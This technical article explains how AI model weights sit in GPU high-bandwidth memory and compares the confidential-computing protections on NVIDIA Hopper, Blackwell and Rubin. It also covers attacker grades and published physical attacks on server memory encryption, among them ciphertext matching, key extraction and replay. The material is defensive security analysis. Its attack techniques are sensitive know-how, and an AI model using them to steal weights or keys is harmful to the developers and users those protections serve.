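# Encrypting GPU high-bandwidth memory and resisting physical attacks on AI accelerators

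## How an AI chip holds model weights and how memory encryption works

A large language model consists of numbers, called weights or parameters, and instructions for multiplying them. Training sets the values of the weights, and inference, which means running the trained model, multiplies them with the user's input. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, the largest models have between several hundred billion and a few trillion parameters.

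The multiplying takes place on AI accelerators, most of which are graphics processing units (GPUs). A GPU die has too little memory to hold a frontier model, so manufacturers put stacks of memory chips beside it in the same package. These stacks, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), hold the weights while the model runs.

Memory encryption hardware encrypts data as it leaves the processor for memory and decrypts it when it returns, so someone who taps the wires or reads the memory chips gets only ciphertext. Server processors already do this for their main memory as part of confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep a workload's data from the machine's owner, operating system and hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines). *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that confidential computing on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, by contrast, controls who may read HBM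 but leaves the weights in the memory cells as plaintext.

### What makes weights unusual

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use the model without restriction, the thief then needs only hardware for inference and the architecture (the order and layout of the multiplications), which the thief may be able to work out from the structure of the weights.

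Weights are also large, with frontier models taking up terabytes. Nevo and colleagues consider this an advantage for the defender, because terabytes are hard to move unnoticed. The advantage is smaller against an attacker with access to the memory itself. Jain and colleagues describe how serving software copies the weights into HBM at startup and keeps them there, unmodified, for as long as the service runs, reading them on every pass through the model. An observer can therefore collect fragments over time and combine them. These reads can repeat quickly, since NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has up to 288 GB of HBM4, the newest generation, and a peak bandwidth of 22 TB/s, enough to read its whole memory in about 13 milliseconds.

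Training is another matter. Each step rewrites the weights, so a capture that takes hours mixes values from many versions of the model.

Weights also keep much of their value when the copy has errors. Rubin does its fastest arithmetic in a format with four bits per number, and developers who round their weights that coarsely accept a small error in nearly every weight. A misread bit in the exponent of a floating-point number can do more damage than rounding because it can multiply a weight many times over, and it is less clear how many such errors a stolen model could contain and still work. A cryptographic key with even one wrong bit decrypts nothing, so a defence that only adds errors to the copy protects weights less well than keys.

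Software can make copied weights harder to interpret. Serving programs normally store weights in long contiguous runs, so an attacker can tell from the raw bytes where each layer begins and ends. CloakLM shuffles this layout with little slowdown, but its stated aim is "cost imposition, not secrecy". An attacker who can read the address mappings can undo the shuffling, so keeping the weights secret requires encryption.

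### The route of one block

At one byte per weight, a 64-byte block holds 64 weights, and a trillion-weight model has about 16 billion such blocks.

The block starts in storage as ciphertext, and a separate key management service releases the key only under set conditions. The server's CPU reads the block into host memory, which consists of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) modules in sockets on the motherboard. The block then goes to the GPU over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its add-in cards. On an ordinary server, the block is plaintext both in host memory and on the PCIe link. With confidential computing, the CPU encrypts the data in system memory, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes, and the block crosses PCIe as ciphertext. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which only the accelerator can decrypt the weights and the host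 passes along ciphertext. Jain and colleagues state that most inference runs without such protection. They point to an earlier attack, Hermes, that rebuilt a neural network without loss from PCIe traffic alone.

Whichever route the block took, it is plaintext once on the GPU die, where a memory controller handles it. In *Beyond Host-Side Control*, Yogananda and Li (2026) divide the controller into a front end that translates the block's address into a position in memory, queues that hold the block until its destination is ready, and a scheduler that issues the DRAM commands in a legal order. Other circuits refresh the memory and add error-correction bits. In current systems the whole controller sits on the GPU die, next to the PHY, the circuitry that drives the wires.

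Those wires run through a silicon interposer, a slab of wiring that joins the GPU die to its HBM stacks. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data wires, divided into 32 independent channels of 64. At 8 Gb/s per wire, each stack transfers about 2 TB/s. Each wire carries eight bits per access, according to *Scaling Routers with In-Package Optics and High-Bandwidth Memories* (2026), so a channel moves 64 bytes in about a nanosecond. (Strictly, these are two 32-byte accesses, one on each half of the channel.) Someone probing one wire would get eight of the 512 bits in each 64-byte block.

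The base die, the bottom chip of the stack, sits at the far end of the interposer. It carries its own PHY, the lower ends of the vertical connections to the chips above (through-silicon vias, or TSVs), and, according to *DL-PIM* (2025), an area for test logic and direct-access ports. With HBM4, manufacturers began making the base die in a logic process, according to *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026). This leaves room on it for extra circuits, perhaps encryption engines.

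The DRAM dies sit above the base die, twelve of them in Rubin's stacks. Each die contains many banks. A bank is a grid of cells where wordlines cross bitlines, with a row of amplifiers, called the row buffer, that reads and writes one row at a time. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) has a diagram of the full hierarchy for the older HBM2. A cell stores one bit as electric charge. The charge leaks, so the controller must keep refreshing it, but some of it remains for a while after the power is cut.

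A read follows the same path in reverse. A bank fetches 256 bits, which travel over three internal buses and down the TSVs, according to *RoMe* (2025). Two such fetches make up the block, which crosses the interposer again and passes through the controller and the on-die cache to the compute cores. The cores need the data in plaintext. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge homomorphic encryption, which allows computing directly on ciphertext, too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference.

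| Where the block is | HBM without encryption | Encryption in the memory controller | What a person would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Ciphertext | Ciphertext | Copy a disk |
| Host memory | Plaintext, unless confidential computing is on | Same | Reach the module sockets |
| PCIe | Plaintext, unless confidential computing is on | Same | Insert a device at the slot |
| Interposer wires | Plaintext | Ciphertext | Open the package |
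| Base die and TSVs | Plaintext | Ciphertext | Open the package, or find a reachable test port |
| DRAM cells | Plaintext | Ciphertext | Open the package and read the stack |
| Cache, registers, compute cores | Plaintext | Plaintext | Probe or measure the working GPU die |

HBM's main physical protection today is that nothing inside the package has a plug-in connector. This protection is substantial because an attacker has to open the package without breaking a chip that draws hundreds of watts.

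### Encrypting the block

The usual cipher is AES (Advanced Encryption Standard). It takes 16 bytes and a secret key of 128 or 256 bits and returns 16 bytes that look random. Anyone with the key can recover the original bytes, but no published method of doing so without it is much faster than trying every key. The 64-byte block holds four AES inputs.

If the hardware encrypted each block with AES alone, equal blocks would give equal ciphertexts, and a stretch of zeros would stand out anywhere in memory. To prevent this, the hardware derives a value T from the block's address and stores C = AES(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T, where P is the plaintext and ⊕ (XOR) gives a 1 for each bit where its two inputs differ and a 0 elsewhere. Equal data at different addresses then looks different. The encryption is still deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address under the same key always gives the same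 ciphertext, so an observer can see when a block changes and when it returns to an earlier value. This reveals almost nothing about weights during inference, because they don't change, but it can reveal more about users' data in the same HBM, which changes constantly.

Counter mode uses AES to compute a pad from the address, a counter that goes up at every write, and the position within the block. The ciphertext is C = P ⊕ pad. The controller can compute the pad while the DRAM is still fetching the data, which hides most of the delay. Each pad must be used only once. If the counter fails to advance between two versions of a block, the pads cancel out, C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′, and an observer learns the exact XOR difference between the old weights and the new. Inference needs one counter value per load, but training needs a new one at every update, and the hardware has to keep track of them all. The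 choice between these modes depends mostly on speed and on the work of tracking counters.

Neither counter mode nor deterministic encryption detects tampering. In counter mode, an attacker who flips one bit of ciphertext flips the same bit of the weight, without knowing the key or the weight. Under deterministic encryption, the same flip scrambles the whole 16-byte block, and the GPU keeps computing with the corrupted data. Ordinary error correction does not help, because anyone can compute valid check bits for altered data.

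A message authentication code (MAC), a short checksum that depends on a secret key, closes this gap. The controller computes the MAC over the ciphertext, the address and the counter, stores it with the block, and recomputes it on every read. With an 8-byte MAC, a forger's guess has one chance in 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) of being right, and the MACs take up an eighth as much memory as the data they protect.

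A MAC check alone does not stop replay, in which an attacker records a block with its counter and MAC and later writes all three back. The check passes because all three were once genuine. Protection against replay, called freshness, requires the chip to store something the attacker cannot reach. A full Rubin GPU holds 4.5 billion blocks, too many to keep a counter for each on the die. The general solution is an integrity tree, a hierarchy of counters or hashes in ordinary memory, with only its root kept on the chip. Inference may need only a single version number for all the weights loaded.

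Up to three keys protect the block, one each for storage, the PCIe link, and HBM. A well-designed chip generates the HBM key at random when it starts, and the key never leaves the chip. The storage key has to come from outside. To receive it, the chip relies on its root of trust, an on-chip unit that holds a permanent identity key and verifies the firmware at boot. In a process called attestation, the root of trust signs a statement of the chip's identity and the firmware it runs. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the key management service checks that statement, then encrypts the storage key so that only the attested environment can decrypt it.

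Attestation makes a GPU's identity key worth stealing, because someone who extracts the key from a single GPU could pose as that GPU and request the weights without attacking HBM.

### Three grades of attacker

A technician with a cheap board is one person with ordinary electronics skills, at most a few thousand dollars, and equipment that fits in a bag. This attacker works at connectors, for instance by placing a bus-tapping circuit board between a processor and its memory modules. HBM has no such connector. The closest of the RAND report's five attacker categories is OC2, one capable individual with several weeks and up to $10,000.

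A well-equipped laboratory can open chip packages, probe live circuits, measure their emissions and induce faults in them. Attackers of this grade include university groups, failure-analysis firms and rich criminal organisations. The grade falls roughly between RAND's OC3 (ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million) and OC4 (100 people, a year, up to $10 million), though Nevo and colleagues place many foreign intelligence agencies in OC4.

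OC5 is a state operation in which about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, using infrastructure and access the state has built up over decades. RAND's highest security level, SL5, describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such operations, while the definitions of the lower levels use the stronger phrase "can likely thwart". *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, uses the same attacker and figures. It adds preventing sabotage to the goal of preventing theft, and it calls for accelerators that protect models even when the hardware itself is physically attacked. It notes that commercial threat models exclude such attacks. A vendor can therefore fully meet its own specification without addressing the OC5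 attacker.

RAND asked its experts how likely a single operation in each category was to succeed with a given method, and four of their answers apply directly to accelerators.

| Method | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetrating physical hardware security | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Side channels (leaks through power, emissions or timing) | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
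| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | up to 20% | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Compromising services and equipment the target uses | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |

The ranking deserves more trust than the percentages. Nevo and colleagues describe the scores as a rough centre of mass of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed widely about side channels, physical access and the most capable states. The scores assume that the target has ordinary company security, apart from whichever defence the method has to defeat. Still, even a top-priority state operation has only about a 50% chance against protected hardware, though its chances are much better if it goes through a supplier. The estimates mostly assume a foreign state working in secret, and RAND says that a state has an easier time if it controls the territory where the data centre is located.

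### Stolen chips, short visits and tampered deliveries

The same attacker can do quite different things depending on when the chip is in reach.

An attacker who steals a whole GPU has unlimited time and can spend months taking the chip apart in a laboratory, even if this ruins it. But the theft cuts the power, and the weights in HBM begin to fade as soon as refresh stops. The identity key remains in the chip permanently. The owner's best remedy is to notice that the GPU is missing and have the key service stop accepting its identity. This fails if nobody counts the GPUs or if the thief returns the chip.

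During a short visit to a data centre, the chip is running, with the weights in HBM and every key in place, but the visitor has only minutes and must not interrupt the service or open the package. The visitor would most likely target the connectors or plant a small device. RAND's experts estimated that operations from OC3 upward have a 60–80% chance of planting a portable device. To counter such visits, Thiergart and colleagues would require two cleared staff to be present at all times in the rooms that hold the hardware, and an escort for everyone else.

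An attacker who tampers with hardware in the supply chain has it for weeks before delivery and can use laboratory tools on it. The owner then installs it, powers it and loads the weights. Attestation is little help, because a tampered-with board can carry a genuine GPU with a genuine key and the correct firmware, and attestation checks nothing else. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues require physical inspection, counterfeit testing and tamper detection for components.

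A hidden device must also send the data it steals out of the building, so the draft adds radio shielding and a physical cap on bandwidth out of the enclaves where the weights are in use. At one megabyte per second, sending a terabyte of weights takes about twelve days, but sending a 32-byte key takes a small fraction of a millisecond.

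## Checking what confidential computing on current GPUs protects

Confidential computing combines several protections, and a GPU can have some of them without the others. For example, a vendor may encrypt the link to the host but leave the memory in plaintext. To judge a vendor's claim, a buyer can ask six questions about a specific product and driver version.

- HBM contents: does the chip encrypt what it writes to HBM, or only control which circuits may read it?
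- Host link: does everything that crosses PCIe travel as ciphertext, including commands and status messages?
- GPU-to-GPU links: does this product encrypt them with the driver on sale today, and for how many GPUs?
- Firmware: who signs it, and what stops someone from loading an altered or outdated version?
- Attestation: which parts of the machine does the signed report cover?
- Threat model: which physical attacks does the vendor exclude?

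If a vendor answers that it encrypts memory, someone who reads the wires or cells still needs a key to recover the data. If the vendor answers only that it "protects", "isolates" or "secures" memory, the chip may just be blocking requests from unauthorised circuits, which does not stop someone who reads the cells without going through the chip.

### How Hopper closes off its memory

NVIDIA first offered confidential computing in 2023 on the H100, a Hopper-generation GPU. The design grew out of copy protection for films. Earlier GPUs kept decoded film frames in a reserved area of memory, and any circuit that read from this area caused a fault if it then tried to write elsewhere. Only the display engine could send the frames out, to the screen. NVIDIA's engineers adapted this mechanism for computing on the Ampere generation, but that version only kept data secret and did not hide the program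 or stop anyone from altering it.

In confidential mode, Hopper divides its memory into an unprotected region and a compute protected region, which holds the weights, the program and the user's data. One firewall stops the host from reading the protected region over PCIe, and another stops other GPUs from reading it over NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), an independent study by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, describes how the memory management unit also confines the compute cores. Once a core has touched the protected region, any attempt to reach memory outside it causes a fault.

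Data crosses the boundary mainly through copy engines, circuits that move blocks of data between memories. They encrypt outgoing data, and they decrypt incoming data and check that nobody has altered it. They use AES-GCM, which combines counter mode with a MAC, with a 256-bit key. A small security processor called SEC2 can also bring data in, but it can only decrypt, not encrypt.

The other end of the connection is a confidential virtual machine, which the CPU isolates from the host's operating system and hypervisor. The GPU cannot read this machine's private memory, so the two sides exchange encrypted data through a shared area called a bounce buffer. The driver and the GPU agree on a secret at startup and derive their session keys from it. On the H100, each of the eight logical copy engines has separate keys for each direction and for user and kernel programs, making 32 keys in total. Both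 sides also count messages, so if an attacker resends an old message, it fails its check.

All of these controls are on the GPU die. They determine which circuits can request data from HBM, but the bits on the wires and in the cells remain plaintext.

This also explains why confidential mode slows the GPU so little. The cores run at full speed on plaintext, and the HBM keeps its full bandwidth. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured throughput losses of 4–8% on the H100, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. NVIDIA reports losses of 1.0% to 7.5% for a 397-billion-parameter model on the newer B300, a Blackwell GPU. It advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but the loss exceeded 2% in 12 of the 14 settings it tested. NVIDIA attributes the losses to the overhead of submitting encrypted commands and to slower transfers from the CPU, neither of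 which involves HBM. A small slowdown is therefore not evidence that a GPU encrypts its memory.

### Why NVIDIA left HBM in plaintext

NVIDIA says it does not encrypt the H100's HBM because the memory is inside the package, where the company considers it secure against common physical attack tools such as bus-tapping boards. (NVIDIA calls these boards interposers, but they are different from the silicon interposer inside the package.) The package does protect the memory from such boards, but not from a laboratory that can open the package.

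The threat model in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) includes "basic physical attacks", such as bus-tapping on PCIe and on the host's DDR memory. It also includes software attacks, rollback to older software, cryptographic attacks and replay. It excludes denial of service and "sophisticated physical attacks". *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), which extends the document to the Blackwell generation, keeps both lists.

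Neither version defines "sophisticated". Gu and colleagues give the examples of opening the package to probe its internal connections and probing the HBM itself. They consider such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip, because modern packages have many layers and dense wiring. That risk strongly deters a thief with one stolen GPU, but is a weaker deterrent to a state that can buy spare GPUs to practise on and needs to succeed only once. RAND's experts, as noted earlier, gave top-priority state operations a 40–60% chance of defeating physical hardware security.

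Jain and colleagues think HBM is left in plaintext because encrypting it would slow every memory access too much. NVIDIA instead bases the choice on which attackers to expect, so a company that expects a state attacker would have to reconsider leaving HBM unencrypted even if encryption slowed memory access just as much.

### Whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts its HBM. *Secure AI*, a marketing page for Blackwell systems from the server maker Supermicro, states that code and data "remain encrypted during computation", which cannot be literally true because the cores compute on plaintext. Jain and colleagues report plaintext HBM on both Hopper and Blackwell.

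The most useful evidence is in the release notes NVIDIA (2025) published for its confidential computing software in August 2025. They describe the B200, a data-centre GPU with HBM, and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition in almost identical paragraphs. The RTX PRO 6000 paragraph adds a sentence stating that the GPU encrypts its traffic with "external video memory DRAM", but NVIDIA makes no such statement about the B200.

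The RTX PRO 6000 uses GDDR7 chips soldered to the circuit board around the GPU, so a person could reach the wires without opening the package, whereas HBM is inside the package. Encrypting GDDR7 while leaving HBM in plaintext fits the reasoning NVIDIA gave for the H100. The claim that "Blackwell encrypts its memory" is true of this one Blackwell product, which may be how it spread to the others.

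A phrase in NVIDIA's white papers could likewise mislead a careful reader into thinking it confirms that Blackwell encrypts HBM. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the keys for encrypting the virtual machine's memory and the GPU's memory are in slots that the hypervisor cannot reach. But Nertney used nearly the same words in 2023 about the H100, which does not encrypt its HBM.

In these documents, NVIDIA does not say whether the B200 and B300 encrypt their HBM, but the evidence suggests that they leave it in plaintext. Jain and colleagues say so directly, and NVIDIA mentions memory encryption for the one product whose memory is outside the package. NVIDIA lists NVLink encryption and a fused signing key among the confidential computing features of the B200 and B300, but not HBM encryption, which would be a strong selling point. A buyer should treat the HBM of both as plaintext until NVIDIA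 states otherwise in writing.

### What "every bus" covers on Vera Rubin

Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. VentureBeat reports that it "encrypts every bus" across the GPUs, the CPUs and the NVLink fabric, and StorageReview also describes every bus as encrypted in transit. "Every bus" could include the 2,048 data wires between a GPU and an HBM4 stack, which an engineer could reasonably call a bus.

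Neither account shows that HBM is encrypted. Both describe links between chips and don't mention HBM. NVIDIA's product page describes a single security domain that covers the GPUs, the CPUs and their interconnects and "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states". That protection may not involve encrypting the memory, since Hopper also protects its memory by blocking access to plaintext.

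It is therefore unclear what protection Rubin's HBM has. NVIDIA would need to say whether the bits on the silicon interposer are ciphertext during inference and, if so, whether the GPU adds a MAC and where the encryption engines are. The location matters because an engine on the HBM base die would leave the interposer wires in plaintext.

### Claims that run ahead of the software

A GPU may have the circuits for a protection before customers can use it. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a Blackwell mode in which up to eight GPUs serve one confidential virtual machine and encrypt their NVLink traffic. In release notes from the same month, NVIDIA allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine on Blackwell and called the limit temporary. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a respondent promised the feature for a coming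 release. A user later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with driver 590.

Hopper's eight-GPU mode, called Protected PCIe, encrypts traffic with the host but leaves NVLink traffic between the GPUs in plaintext. Nertney and Mandakolathur state this clearly, but elsewhere in the same paper they write that any request or response entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted. A buyer who read only that passage would wrongly conclude that Hopper encrypts NVLink traffic.

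Key replacement has a similar gap. An AES-GCM key can safely encrypt only a limited number of messages, because each message needs a new counter value. According to the white paper, NVIDIA's software replaces keys automatically, but according to the August 2025 release notes, it did not yet do so on Blackwell or in Hopper's eight-GPU mode. For the eight-GPU mode, NVIDIA warned that an attacker with access to the system could collect ciphertext and try to break it or the key, and advised customers to restart the virtual machine to get new keys.

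| | Hopper H100 | Blackwell B200 and B300 | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory contents | Plaintext HBM | Plaintext HBM according to Jain and colleagues; no explicit answer from NVIDIA | Encrypted GDDR7 | No explicit answer from NVIDIA |
| Host link | Ciphertext | Ciphertext | Ciphertext | Ciphertext, according to press reports |
| GPU-to-GPU links | Plaintext in the eight-GPU mode | Ciphertext for up to eight GPUs, with recent drivers | One GPU per virtual machine in the August 2025 release | Ciphertext across the rack, according to press reports |
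| Sophisticated physical attacks | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope | No list on NVIDIA's product page |

### Firmware and attestation

NVIDIA signs all the firmware that runs on its GPUs. The GPU's boot code verifies the firmware of the first security processor, and on boards that have a separate security chip, that chip checks it too. The first processor then checks the signature on the next processor's firmware, and so on. An attacker who controls the host can supply modified firmware, but the GPU will not run it.

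Attestation lets a customer check the result remotely. At manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private identity key into each GPU. The GPU combines a secret stored in its fuses with measurements (hashes) of its firmware to derive another key, which it uses to sign the attestation report. The identity key certifies this signing key, and a chain of certificates links the identity key to NVIDIA. The report holds up to 64 measurements, which a verifier compares with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each firmware and driver version. The verifier also asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates.

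The measurements cover firmware and some important registers. NVIDIA chose not to measure every register and all of memory because there are too many possible states to produce reference values for. A clean report therefore shows only that a genuine GPU is running approved firmware in confidential mode.

A failed report can also have an innocent cause. When a Hopper GPU has a faulty HBM channel, technicians can permanently disable that channel by programming fuses, and the GPU keeps using the others. NVIDIA warns that this repair changes the measurements, so drivers older than r550.127.05 report a mismatch. Operators need repair records to distinguish such a mismatch from tampering. Without them, staff may get used to accepting failures without investigating.

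The GPU's developer mode needs a similar check. It keeps encryption on but re-enables the performance counters, which an attacker could use to infer what the GPU is doing. Normally the driver blocks work until someone marks the GPU as ready, which should happen after attestation. In developer mode the GPU is already marked ready, which NVIDIA's release notes list as a known issue. Attestation would reveal the mode, but a customer who skips attestation gets no warning.

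Nertney adds that confidential mode disables the GPU's JTAG port, which engineers use for debugging, and limits the server's remote-management controller to basic health data. A buyer should ask whether confidential mode also disables the direct-access test ports on the HBM base die, since those could expose the plaintext.

### What independent researchers found on the H100

NVIDIA keeps most of the firmware and much of the software closed, so outsiders have to infer how the system works. Gu and colleagues modified the open parts of NVIDIA's driver to record its exchanges with the GPU, intercepted calls to the closed parts, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They tested one H100 at a time, attached to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server.

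To see what the host could still reach, Gu and colleagues read the GPU's entire 16-megabyte register window, four bytes at a time, in normal and in confidential mode. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero and 1,042 fields, about 0.02%, returned something else, so the firewall evidently hides nearly everything. The purpose of the remaining fields is unclear because NVIDIA does not publish a description of its control registers. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain why these fields must stay visible.

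They then followed six routes by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the route that carries management commands, the GPU and driver encrypt the contents of each message but leave most of the surrounding information in plaintext, including the pointers that mark the next message to read. An attacker who controls the host can follow the progress of these commands. Changing the pointers might also let the attacker make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder some of them. On another route, 4,096-byte transfers took noticeably longer than small ones, so timing could reveal a transfer's size. The queues that feed the SEC2 processor also leave some pointers and completion signals unprotected.

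These findings concern the activity around the data, and none of them exposes model weights. Gu and colleagues reported them to NVIDIA. Applications load their data through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, but the researchers could not judge whether that route leaks because CUDA's code is closed.

Gu and colleagues also point out that the GPU's protection depends on the CPU's. The weights pass through the confidential virtual machine before they reach the GPU, and that machine has full authority to configure the GPU. An attacker who breaks into it does not need to defeat the GPU's protections. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in the AMD and Intel technologies that isolate such machines.

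### Designs from outside NVIDIA

Researchers were working on confidential GPUs before Hopper, and Gu and colleagues review the main proposals. Graviton changed the GPU's command processor, but its inventors could test it only in emulation because they could not alter NVIDIA's hardware. HIX changed the connection between CPU and GPU, but it does not protect against hardware attacks on PCIe or GPU memory.

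Ascend-CC, a research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, addresses the dependence on the CPU by not requiring the customer to trust the host. This removes the confidential virtual machine as a point of attack. The model and data stay encrypted until they reach the accelerator, and the host gives up access to the accelerator memory that a task uses. Attestation covers the task as well as the device. However, restricting the host's access does not by itself protect HBM cells from someone who reads them directly.

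AMD's Instinct accelerators and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) also keep weights in HBM, so a buyer needs the same six answers from AMD and Google. NVIDIA's answers do not apply to them, because each company designs its own firmware and access controls. If a vendor says only that an accelerator "supports confidential computing", the buyer should assume that the data in its HBM is unencrypted.

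### Shuffling the weights as a stopgap

Companies cannot add encryption engines to GPUs they already own that have plaintext HBM. CloakLM, the software by Jain and colleagues that hides the layout of weights in memory, works on existing hardware. It shapes PCIe traffic to leave an attacker less bandwidth for copying data. It also changes the order of layers and parts of layers in memory, and scatters the weights across physical HBM pages so that neighbouring pages no longer hold neighbouring parts of the model.

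Jain and colleagues designed it against attackers who get raw bytes but no map of where each tensor (a block of weights) lies. Such an attacker could be a person with a device on the PCIe link, another customer's GPU on the same fabric, or a neighbouring machine in a shared data centre. They cite an earlier attack, TunnelS, which used a modified driver to copy HBM contents over PCIe during idle moments without running any code on the victim's machine.

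CloakLM trusts the serving machine's operating system, drivers and firmware, whereas confidential computing assumes that the host may be hostile. An attacker who compromises the serving machine therefore gets the page mappings that undo the shuffling. An attacker who reads the entire HBM may get them too, because GPUs normally keep their page tables in their own memory. Even without the tables, this attacker has every weight in plaintext and has to work out how the shuffled pages fit together. Nobody has shown how long that would take a state with time and computing power, and there is no key length from which to estimate it. CloakLM is therefore useful against another tenant or someone with brief physical access, but buyers cannot count on it against an attacker with a laboratory.

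### Measuring the result against the SL5 draft

Two controls in the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues apply directly to these designs. SC-49 calls for a memory boundary that the device controls, and Hopper comes close. The GPU's hardware and signed firmware enforce the protected region, and the host cannot open it while the GPU is in confidential mode. The host can switch that mode off only through a reset, during which the GPU blocks access to its memory until it has erased the contents. The customer still has to attest the GPU after every reset to know which mode it is in, and has to accept 1,042 unexplained register fields.

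SR-9 calls for tamper protection wherever data is in plaintext, and here plaintext travels much farther. On an H100, it is present in the GPU die, the silicon interposer and every HBM stack, so the protection would have to enclose the whole package. In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, plaintext also crosses the NVLink wires and switch chips between the GPUs, so the protection would have to cover most of a circuit board. NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, so it does not require such an enclosure.

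If the GPU die encrypted the data it writes to HBM, only the die would need tamper protection. Leaving HBM in plaintext would require tamper sensors around the whole package, which needs a cooling plate on top.

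## Learning from physical attacks on encrypted server memory

Server CPUs from Intel and AMD already encrypt their main memory, but in 2025 and 2026 university researchers defeated that encryption with homemade circuit boards. Their four attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop, exploit how the processors apply AES rather than a flaw in AES itself, so a GPU that encrypted its HBM the same way would have the same weaknesses.

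The attacks target three trusted execution environments (TEEs). Intel's SGX protects a single program in a region of memory called an enclave, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. In each attack, the attacker controls the server's operating system and fits a bus-tapping board between a memory module and its slot. Control of the operating system is a fair assumption because confidential computing exists to protect data from a hostile operating system.

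### Why server memory encryption became weaker

The original SGX, on Intel's desktop and laptop chips, varied an input to the cipher at every write, so writing the same data twice gave two different ciphertexts. It also protected against replay. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave up both properties when it moved SGX to server chips, to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Encryption in the server version is deterministic, and the only input that varies is the address. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) lists AMD and Arm among the companies that have also abandoned the stronger cryptography. Intel has since discontinued the original version, partly for performance reasons, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026).

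Designers of HBM encryption will face the same pressure. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM, more than 500 times the old SGX limit, and HBM moves data much faster than server memory does.

### Reading a key by matching ciphertexts

Suppose a program signs messages with a secret key and works through the key two bits at a time. For each pair of bits, it copies one of four prepared values, A, B, C or D, into block 5 of memory. In this table, two characters represent a 16-byte ciphertext.

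| Key bits | Value written to block 5 | Ciphertext if only the address varies | Ciphertext if a counter varies too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | C | 4E | 4E |
| 01 | B | 91 | 07 |
| 10 | C | 4E | B8 |
| 11 | D | D7 | 63 |

With deterministic encryption, an observer can see that the first and third pairs of bits are equal. An observer who has also seen the ciphertexts of A, B, C and D at block 5, and knows which is which, can recover the whole key without decrypting anything. With a counter, the ciphertexts never repeat, so the observer cannot match them.

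Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used this principle in WireTap. Their board slows the DDR4 memory bus so that second-hand electronics can record the traffic without altering it. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the attack extracted a server's SGX attestation key within 45 minutes. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, puts the cost of the hardware at under $1,000. With the key, the researchers forged attestation reports that Intel's verification software accepted. They used one to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that runs its contracts in enclaves, and received the secret seed that the network gives to trusted machines.

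TEE.fail, from the same two universities, extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier research had put the cost of tapping a memory bus at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues did it for under $1,000, using tweezers, simple soldering irons and cheap old logic analysers (instruments that record digital signals). Their equipment could record only one memory channel, and the server needed at least 16 to run SGX and TDX, but because they controlled the operating system, they could place the data they wanted on that channel.

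They needed only one signing operation to obtain the key used for both SGX and TDX attestation, on a machine that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. Anyone with this key can sign a report claiming that any computer is a genuine, protected Intel machine. They also took a Secret Network node's private key directly from its enclave, so better protection for the attestation software would not have been enough.

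AMD's newest server chips were vulnerable too. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but the ciphertext still crosses the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran in a confidential virtual machine. OpenSSL's signing code takes the same time whatever the key is, but constant timing does not hide repeated ciphertexts.

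### Putting old data back

Even if encryption never produces the same ciphertext twice, an attacker can still replay old ciphertext. Suppose block 1 holds a program, block 2 holds a setting that allows outsiders to inspect the program, and block 3 holds a MAC over block 2. All three blocks are encrypted in memory, and this table shows their decrypted contents.

| Moment | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
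|---|---|---|---|
| After setup | Program | Inspection on | MAC of "on" |
| The program turns inspection off | Program | Inspection off | MAC of "off" |
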